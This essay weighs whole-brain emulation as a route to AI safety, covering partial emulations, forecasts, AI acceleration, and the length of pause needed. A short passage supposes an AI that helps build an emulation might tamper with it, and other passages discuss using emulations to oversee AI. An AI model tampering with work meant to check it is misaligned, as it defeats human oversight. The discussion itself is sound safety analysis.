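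Critics of emulation research use "partial emulation" very broadly. An accurate model of how one neuron behaves over several weeks would count, because it might show how neurons learn, even though it could not think or speak. By this definition, partial emulations will almost certainly come before whole ones, but they may not be useful for building other kinds of AI. Evolution shaped the brain's wiring to suit biological neurons, so the same wiring may not help much in an artificial network whose neurons behave differently.

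For the fourth step, the critics point to the history of AI safety research. In their view, people who studied how advanced AI might work in order to make it safe sped up AI progress and still haven't found a way to make it safe. Ideas spread through publications and when staff change jobs, and knowing that a method works encourages others to try it. The critics accept that AI has taken few ideas from neuroscience so far. They say this is because neuroscientists don't yet understand the brain's algorithms well enough to give AI companies much to use.

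The critics suggest that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, while solving nearly all of them would be great. Those percentages are only illustrative, but we can express the underlying tradeoff simply. Suppose partial results do an amount of harm *H* whether or not anyone completes an emulation, and completing one does an amount of good *G*. If the project creates a chance *p* of completing one, it is worthwhile only when

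p × G > H.

If *G* is ten times *H*, for example, *p* has to be more than 10%. A project with a few hundred million dollars probably has a much smaller chance, since the first human connectome alone might cost $100 billion. However, *p* should include the chance that a later project succeeds because of what this one learned.

### Filling the gaps by training

When modellers can't measure part of a brain, they can train the model until it performs well. Critics argue that this training makes the model more capable but weakens the reason to think it has human values.

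An emulation could behave like its donor for 30 seconds because its developers measured fast signalling accurately. If they had no data on how synapses change over days, they might train a substitute learning rule until the emulation learned new skills as quickly as a person does. That rule might be excellent for learning languages but affect guilt or friendship quite differently from the brain's own rule. After a year, the emulation could be very competent but no longer much like its donor.

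Training favours ability over human character. Many different rules can produce a given skill, but few are close to the one the brain uses, and a performance score may not distinguish those few from the rest, as the fly vision models showed. Skills are also much quicker to test than concern for others.

Once an emulation team had filled a gap this way, AI companies could copy the method. They could take whichever emulated parts of the brain worked, train replacements for the rest, and keep training the system to be more capable long after the team would have stopped. The objection is much weaker against a model based mostly on brain measurements, so funders could reasonably ask how much of a proposed emulation would come from training.

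### Ways to keep the parts from spreading

It would be very difficult for a project to work in secret until it had a complete emulation, because the work would take many years and need a large staff. The project would also need more than a thousand microscopes, and suppliers would notice an order of that size.

Copying the brain without trying to understand it would still produce partial emulations that others could use to build AI. A method that can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of one, and the team would have to test it on small pieces first. Testing on animals creates the same problem. If researchers emulated a mouse, somebody else could enlarge the model of its cortex and train it. The emulated mouse might never become dangerous, however long it ran, but people might still build something dangerous from its cortex.

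A project could also leave out the plasticity rules, since these are probably what AI companies would most want. The emulation would then be frozen, and the critics think a person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as existing language models. Some supporters hope to get more from short-lived copies by having each one do a small piece of a task and pass its notes to others. One critic guesses that this is very unlikely to work if the copies last 30 minutes, plausible if they last five to ten hours, and likely to work if they last a month. But a copy needs to form new memories to work for even a few hours, so the developers would have to put back at least some of the plasticity rules.

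### A company looking for the core algorithm

Investors are already paying for research on brain-derived AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish, founded in 2025, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. About a fifth came from Bezos, and other investors included Alphabet's venture capital arm. Co-founder Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, previously led work on a Meta wristband that lets people control devices with hand gestures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

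Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, equipped with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a repeating unit of the cortex. One of the company's neuroscientists has described the aim as discovering the brain's "core algorithm". SiliconANGLE reports that the company hopes to cut the energy AI uses by more than a factor of ten and expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to release a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it. Accurate plasticity rules might be very useful for such a model.

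Flourish isn't trying to copy a person, so it has no commercial reason to study the circuits behind guilt or compassion unless they make its models work better. Its existence supports the critics' claim that somebody would use partial results. Emulation research probably receives only a few tens of millions of dollars a year, so this investment exceeds a decade of the field's funding. Another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and a similar amount of money.

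But Flourish also weakens the case against emulation research. If well-funded companies are going to search for the brain's algorithms anyway, an emulation project adds less to the danger. The critics concede that if one of these companies found the algorithms first, an emulation project would reveal little that was new, and racing to finish a human emulation might make sense.

### Mapping the brain without modelling its neurons

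Some kinds of emulation research may help safety more than they help AI companies. Steve Byrnes makes this case for brain mapping in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He agrees with much of the critics' argument, and expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would. AI developers could even use artificial substitutes for the parts they didn't understand, which wouldn't work for a team trying to copy a particular person.

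Byrnes wants scientists to work out the steering subsystem before the cortex. Otherwise, developers might have a powerful learning algorithm and want to make it compassionate, but not know how. He complains that nearly all neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning subsystem.

A complete connectome could help correct this imbalance. In the cortex, it would mainly record what one animal had learned, just as the connection strengths in a trained AI model record the result of training but show little about the training method. Scientists have also already studied the cortex intensively. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, and researchers have traced few of them except where they matter for a common disease, such as the hunger circuits involved in obesity. Byrnes would most like a human map, because the drives behind human social behaviour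 may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

The critics find this somewhat persuasive, but they doubt that funders can reliably tell safe projects from dangerous ones. And a team that wants to emulate a person can't stop at the steering subsystem, because it also needs the cortex.

The 2016 proposal for an evolutionary search divides the research in a similar way. It suggests that better neuron models would help people build brain-derived AI but better scanning might not, so supporters of emulation could fund scanning and not neuron modeling. One drawback is that the neuron models would then probably arrive last, when computers might be cheap enough to run many emulations at once.

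AI developers might also be able to use brain data without modelling neurons at all. A commenter on the proposal suggested in 2020 that they could train an artificial network to imitate recorded brain activity. Suppose a person looks at thousands of photographs while a scanner records their brain. Developers could train a network to label the same photographs while also matching the recordings, by minimising

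total error = labelling error + λ × mismatch with the brain,

where λ sets how much the match matters. The recordings would show the network which photographs the person's brain treats as similar, and this could help it to learn from fewer examples. The commenter compares this to giving a language model a head start by training it on a large body of text.

The commenter also asks what people would do with so much expensive data during the decades between the first insect scan and the first human emulation. Someone would very likely use it to train AI. The resulting network would not be a copy of any particular person, so it would lack the safety that people hope to get from choosing a good donor.

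So far, data on brain activity are much scarcer than text. A commenter on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* describes a large AI model applied to the MICrONS data from a mouse, but researchers used it to study how the mouse's brain works. The commenter hopes similar work could explain empathy. Scanning projects could produce far more data, but a scan of a dead brain shows its structure, not its activity. Training AI on such scans would require a different method, such as copying patterns of connections.

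### Would emulation research speed up AI?

A 2026 estimate suggests that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. Suppose advanced AI is *T* years away and neuroscience is responsible for a share *s* of the progress toward it. If the world spends *N* dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, the project pays for $100 million ÷ (N × T) of that research. The acceleration in years is then

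s × T × $100 million ÷ (N × T) = s × $100 million ÷ N.

With *s* at 3% and *N* at $1.5 billion, this comes to 0.002 years, or about 0.7 days. The low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. The estimate labels these figures as days per year until advanced AI, but they are total days because *T* cancels out.

The value of *s* comes partly from a list of 20 major ideas in deep learning. Two of them, the neural network and a design for processing images, clearly drew on neuroscience. Another five have a weak connection to it, and the other 13 have none. Counting the ideas equally understates the importance of the neural network, because almost everything else on the list depends on it. But that idea dates from 1958, and neuroscience has contributed very little in recent years, so 3% may well be too high for the near future.

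*N* is also uncertain, because another part of the same estimate puts similar spending at $2 billion to $4 billion. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Acceleration from $100 million |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 0.7 days |
| Relevant neuroscience costs $3 billion a year | 0.4 days |
| Neuroscience provides 10% of AI progress | 2.4 days |
| Emulation research helps AI ten times as much per dollar as other neuroscience | 7 days |
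| Both of the last two | 24 days |

The fourth row matters most because the central estimate assumes that emulation research is no more useful to AI than other neuroscience, while the critics argue that it is much more useful. The 10% figure assumes a 20% chance each decade of a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years, which averages one year per decade.

Even 24 days is a small effect, but the formula only works for a project that is a small part of neuroscience. It relies on a history in which nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, so it is little help in estimating the effect of a project that has tens of billions of dollars and almost succeeds. A typical grant for emulation research could be nearly harmless even if the critics are right about such a project.

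### Now that other AI is far ahead

AI companies have made rapid progress with almost no help from neuroscience, so a partial emulation would speed them up only if it gave their models something they lacked. It could plausibly help models learn continuously or use less energy, and Flourish is working on both. AI that can do research might also extract useful ideas from brain data faster than people can, which would give an emulation project less time to finish before others used its results.

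The critics think that supporters of emulation face a dilemma. If an emulated person could outthink existing AI, the brain must have abilities that AI lacks, and AI companies could take those abilities from a partial emulation. If the brain has no such abilities, partial emulations would be fairly harmless, but a complete one would not be much use either. This is a good argument against relying on an emulated person to make themselves superhuman before AI reaches that level. It is a weaker argument against using emulations as trusted minds to check other AI, because a trustworthy mind could be useful without having any ability that AI lacks.

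Partial emulations would matter more if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. Governments could enforce the agreement by counting chips and inspecting data centres, but researchers who needed only a microscope and an ordinary computer would be much harder to watch. If those researchers discovered a far more efficient learning algorithm, people could break the agreement with fewer chips. Any such agreement would therefore have to cover emulation projects, even though a long pause would give them their best chance of finishing.

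Brain-derived designs could also make AI less safe without making it arrive sooner. Researchers have spent years learning how to inspect and train language models, and their methods are still imperfect. If a company switched to a design based on the cortex, some of those methods might no longer work, and researchers would have to develop new ones while the company was already selling the product.

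## Whether emulation could arrive in time to affect the development of AI

Forecasts put the first human emulation at least two decades away, while some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. If both are right, emulation can affect the development of AI only if somebody holds AI back long enough. AI would probably also have to do much of the work of building the emulation.

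### Forecasts of the first human emulation

In each scenario of Sandberg's 2014 model, an emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Sandberg drew the three dates at random. For hardware, he varied the level of detail around level 5 of the roadmap's scale, gave each project between $1 million and $1 billion to spend on computers, and extended past trends in computing power until they levelled off. He assumed that serious scanning research would begin within 30 years and typically take another ten years. Neuroscience had the widest range because he doubted anyone could estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take.

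Among the scenarios that succeeded, half did so by 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% succeeded before 2040. But in a fifth of all scenarios computers never became powerful enough, so the overall chance of an emulation by 2064 was 40%. When Sandberg used a different set of historical data on computing power, the median was five years earlier, in 2059, but 51% of the scenarios failed. He describes the inputs as largely his own guesses. The model also omits the possibility that AI speeds up the research, which matters far more now than it did in 2014.

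Neuroscientists as a group are more pessimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a fixed list of years. The options on either side of 2125 were 2095 and 2150, so anyone who thought 2115 or 2135 most likely would have chosen 2125.

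Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation to reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if researchers had only general data on how that species' neurons behave, and 62% if they had recorded the individual's brain cells beforehand. On the easier question of whether anyone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The field is therefore split on whether the plan could work even in principle, which the median does not show. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists contacted responded.

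Schons gives the most optimistic dates, based on conversations with experts and on technological trends. He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly brain or one of similar size in three to eight years, a mouse brain in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. His budget also assumes that scanning gets much cheaper. The Allen Institute also expects a human emulation in a few decades, but its article draws on the same research project, so it isn't independent support.

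| Forecast | Method | First human emulation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | Random scenarios built from one researcher's guesses | 2064, if it ever happens | 2053 to 2080 (middle half) |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, surveyed in 2024 | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 (10% to 90%) |
| Schons, 2026 | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |

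The last two forecasts differ partly because they predict different things. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it came from. A plan that relies on a trustworthy donor needs this kind of emulation. Schons's date is for a generic emulation, so it is too early for such a plan even if he is right. On the other hand, most of the neuroscientists in the survey don't work on emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world do.

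The late 2040s would also be too early if modellers needed recordings of a whole human brain. Sampling 86 billion neurons 200 times a second gives about 1.7 × 10¹³ measurements a second. The largest recordings today cover about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10⁷ measurements a second, about 860,000 times fewer. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. At that pace, reaching the required rate would take another 50 years, and physical limits would probably stop progress first. Schons's forecast therefore depends on researchers learning to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

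One large project to model the human brain has barely started. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train the model, and there are doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful. The data collection alone would last until about 2031, and the resulting model might be only a simulation rather than an emulation.

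### How far ahead AI is

By late 2026, AI was already speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

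In August, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at only 50%. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. However, most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that the public,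 AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly.

Emulation would probably come too late even if Lifland and colleagues' forecast is a decade too early. In that case, AI would outperform human researchers in 2037, about ten years before Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, but says the speed of AI development has made him less certain that it would help.

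### Building an emulation with AI's help

These forecasts could be far too slow if AI takes over the research. How much time it saves depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose emulation would take people 22 years, as Schons's date implies, and AI makes all the thinking and computing 100 times faster but leaves the physical work at its present speed. The new total is

22 × (physical share + (1 − physical share) ÷ 100).

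If half the time is physical, the project still takes 11 years. If a tenth is, it takes about two and a half.

Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because dozens of steps have to happen in order and chemistry limits the speed of many of them. A more optimistic 2026 estimate is that very advanced AI might produce an emulation in six months if almost everything worked the first time, but that more than a year is more realistic.

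The first delay would come from learning the plasticity rules. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and AI couldn't make them grow much faster. AI might make more progress by simulating the chemistry inside synapses, because it could both choose what to simulate and speed up the software.

The team would then have to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and probably several, because a mistake in a human scan would waste the donor's brain. Each attempt might take two months. A cautious team would also test the method on monkeys, which would take longer.

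To scan a human brain, technicians would cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Embedding, expanding, staining and imaging one block takes four or five days, mostly spent waiting for chemicals to act. Each block needs about 1.5 hours of hands-on work, so the whole brain would need 1.8 million hours, or roughly 900 people working for a year. Robots could do this work, but someone would have to build them first.

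Finishing the imaging in a year would require 16,000 of the fast microscopes, which nobody has built yet, and finishing in two months would require 96,000. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so even 16,000 is several decades of current output. They could expand production, but that would also take time.

The table adds up the time these steps would take in two hypothetical projects. The slower project also tests the finished copy for a year as the copy experiences it, which takes about two and a half months at five times real time, plus a few weeks to analyse the results.

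| Step | Almost everything works | Several setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Growing neurons and learning the plasticity rules | 2 months | 6 months |
| Emulating mice | 2 months | 8 months |
| Preparing and scanning the human brain | 2 months | 12 months |
| Testing the copy | Skipped | 3 months |
| Total | 6 months | 29 months |

The fast project skips the tests that would show whether the copy still had the donor's values, so it is a poor choice for a plan whose purpose is safety.

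Relying on AI to develop emulation also raises a problem of trust, which more microscopes can't solve. If people trusted the AI enough to let it design the scan, fill in the plasticity rules and check the result, they would have less need for a trustworthy emulation. If they didn't trust it, they would have to worry that it had tampered with the emulation. They could reduce this risk by having people check each step or by comparing the work of several AI systems, but that would slow the project.

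### Copying trusted people to work on AI safety

Salamon, in the talk based on joint work with Shulman, makes the best case for using emulated people to make AI safe. If a country developed emulation four years before its rivals, a lead like the one the United States had with the atomic bomb, and ran its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than real time, they could do four thousand years of research before the rivals caught up. Computers would also seem slower to the researchers, giving them more time to follow what their experimental AI programs were doing.

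Other supporters add that emulated people could approve an AI's decisions one by one, which would be slow and expensive for biological people. A society with many emulations would also have more reason to guard its computers, because criminals might use stolen ones to imprison a copied mind. Those precautions could later make it harder for a dangerous AI to spread.

The argument from lead time depends heavily on speed. At five times real time, about the most that existing chips might allow, a four-year lead would give each emulated researcher only 20 years of working time. That would still be valuable, but a government could get the same amount of work from five times as many living researchers at a small fraction of the cost. Emulation has a clear advantage only when one mind has to work through a problem in sequence, or when the same trusted person is needed in many places.

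Critics also doubt that an emulation would be easier to trust than an AI. Researchers have experience testing language models but not emulated brains, and a slightly inaccurate copy might behave as though it were drunk or insane. This is a strong objection to trusting the first copies immediately, but a weaker one to trusting a copy that has passed long tests, because the donor's record is evidence about the copy's motives and no equivalent record exists for a new kind of AI. However, the long tests would use up much of the time that the emulation was supposed to save.

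### Enhancing a copy into a safe superintelligence

The 2016 proposal for an evolutionary search is more ambitious because its supporters would enhance a copy until it could design safe de novo AI. A single emulation might be enough, so the cost of running a large staff would matter less.

The main objection is that everyone else would have to stop improving ordinary AI while the emulation was being enhanced. Ordinary AI would already be more capable and much easier to improve, so any company that broke the agreement to stop could overtake the emulation. The 17 rounds of careful enhancement in an earlier example would take 51 months, starting only after somebody had built the emulation.

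Enhancement also risks value drift, and critics think the effects of enhancement might be harder to understand in a brain than in an AI whose developers chose its design. Developers don't fully understand their AI models either, so that comparison could go either way. Time is a much clearer problem, because the plan requires a pause that lasts for years, with the strictest enforcement just when breaking the agreement would be most tempting.

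### Studying a copy to learn what people value

An emulation could also be useful without becoming powerful. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emulation, brought together 60 experts in Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss how brain research might help align AI. The workshop's report suggests that emulation could improve our understanding of human nature enough to make alignment possible. Researchers could study an emulation as an example of human values and use what they learned to train other AI.

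Critics reply that researchers already have better sources of information about human values. Language models have learned a great deal about them from human writing, and researchers can interview living people. One emulation would represent only one person, so studying humanity this way would require many fatal scans. Neuroscience might also explain much of what matters, such as how the brain produces sympathy, long before anyone finished an emulation.

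However, an emulation would allow an experiment that is impossible with living people. Researchers could restore the same saved mind a thousand times, give it the same moral arguments in a different order each time, and see which conclusions depended on the order. With hour-long sessions, the computing would cost about $40 million. A copy with slightly wrong plasticity rules might still be accurate for an hour, so this use needs less fidelity than the other two.

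Finding out what someone would believe after decades of reflection would be much harder. An emulation running at five times real time would take ten years to do 50 years of thinking, and small errors in its plasticity rules could change the answer over that period. The short experiments might eventually be worth doing, but they could not replace other ways of deciding what goals to give an AI.

### Bostrom's two transitions

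Even if emulation arrived first and went well, the world would still face the second transition Bostrom warned about, to more powerful de novo AI. Salamon also thinks emulation is unstable, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than living ones. The result would be either de novo AI or a lasting halt to research.

Let *e* be the chance that the transition to emulation ends in disaster, *a* the chance that de novo AI does if nobody builds emulations first, and *b* the chance that it does if emulations are there to help. Developing emulation first is safer only if

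1 − (1 − e)(1 − b) < a.

Suppose *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%. Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to below 15.8%, a cut of about a fifth. If *e* is 15%, they would have to reduce it to below 5.9%, a cut of about 70%. Salamon thought emulation would probably improve the odds overall. She was much less sure that anyone could make it arrive before AI, because the same research would speed up brain-like AI.

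AI is now far ahead of emulation. AI that could build an emulation in a year would already be powerful, so part of the danger from de novo AI would come before the emulation existed. Emulations could reduce only the remaining danger, and they would add risks of their own. This strengthens Bostrom's objection, unless people had stopped AI development at a level they could control.

### How long a pause would have to last

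Emulation therefore matters most if governments stop AI development before it becomes too dangerous and hold it there until an emulation is ready. A simple calculation shows what it would be worth to have the emulation sooner. Suppose a pause has the same chance, *h*, of collapsing in each month. The chance that it lasts at least *t* months is e^(−ht), where *e* is now the constant 2.718. If an emulation takes *T* months to build, and earlier investment makes it arrive *D* months sooner, the investment helps only if the pause collapses during those *D* months. The probability of that is

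e^(−h(T−D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ h D e^(−hT).

If the pause is very stable, the emulation will arrive in time anyway. If it is very unstable, the emulation will be too late either way. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the average pause lasts as long as it takes to build the emulation. The maximum is

D ÷ (eT).

The 2026 estimate assumes that spending $100 million before advanced AI arrives would save only about 0.3 months, because AI would soon redo most of the work better. If building the emulation takes 12 months, the chance that the investment determines whether emulation arrives in time is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9%.

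The table also shows the chance that the emulation is ready before the pause collapses and the chance that there is time for another 51 months of enhancement.

| Average length of pause | Emulation ready in time | Enhanced emulation ready in time | Chance that saving 0.3 months matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | Almost none | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 72% | 17% | 0.6% |
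| 10 years | 90% | 59% | 0.2% |

Lengthening the pause would help far more than starting emulation research early. Extending the average pause from one year to three raises the chance of having an emulation in time by 35 percentage points, nearly 40 times the most the $100 million could add.

The estimate then allows for everything else that has to go right. It puts the chance that governments agree to a pause and that emulations turn out to be useful at 1%, and assumes that having them in time would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Using 0.3% as a typical chance that the investment matters, the benefit is

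0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003,

or three in a million for $100 million. Each of these numbers is a guess. If early research saved three months instead of 0.3 and the chance of a useful pause were 10%, the benefit would be 100 times larger. The assumption that a pause is equally likely to collapse in any month is also doubtful, since governments might agree on a fixed end date or extend the pause because an emulation was nearly finished.

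A pause would also have to begin at the right time. If it began now, today's AI would have to help build the emulation. If its help cut Schons's 22 years to 11, even a pause with an expected length of ten years would have only a one-in-three chance of lasting until a human emulation was ready. Starting the pause later, when AI is better, would shorten the project, but that AI would also be more dangerous.

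The main proposals from AI companies would slow AI down by much less than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He does want AI development to slow down, and one of his proposals is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help develop the next one.

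Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model of this rule's effects. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If that version stayed in place, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company has also postponed training its next AI system by six weeks, which the model suggests would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

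None of these delays would leave time for an emulation that takes a year to build, but Amodei's rule would let a government agency extend the waiting period substantially. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years, because he doubts that anyone will soon learn to align superintelligent AI. A slowdown that long could give an emulation project time to finish, though supporters of the slowdown would want it even if no one were working on emulation.
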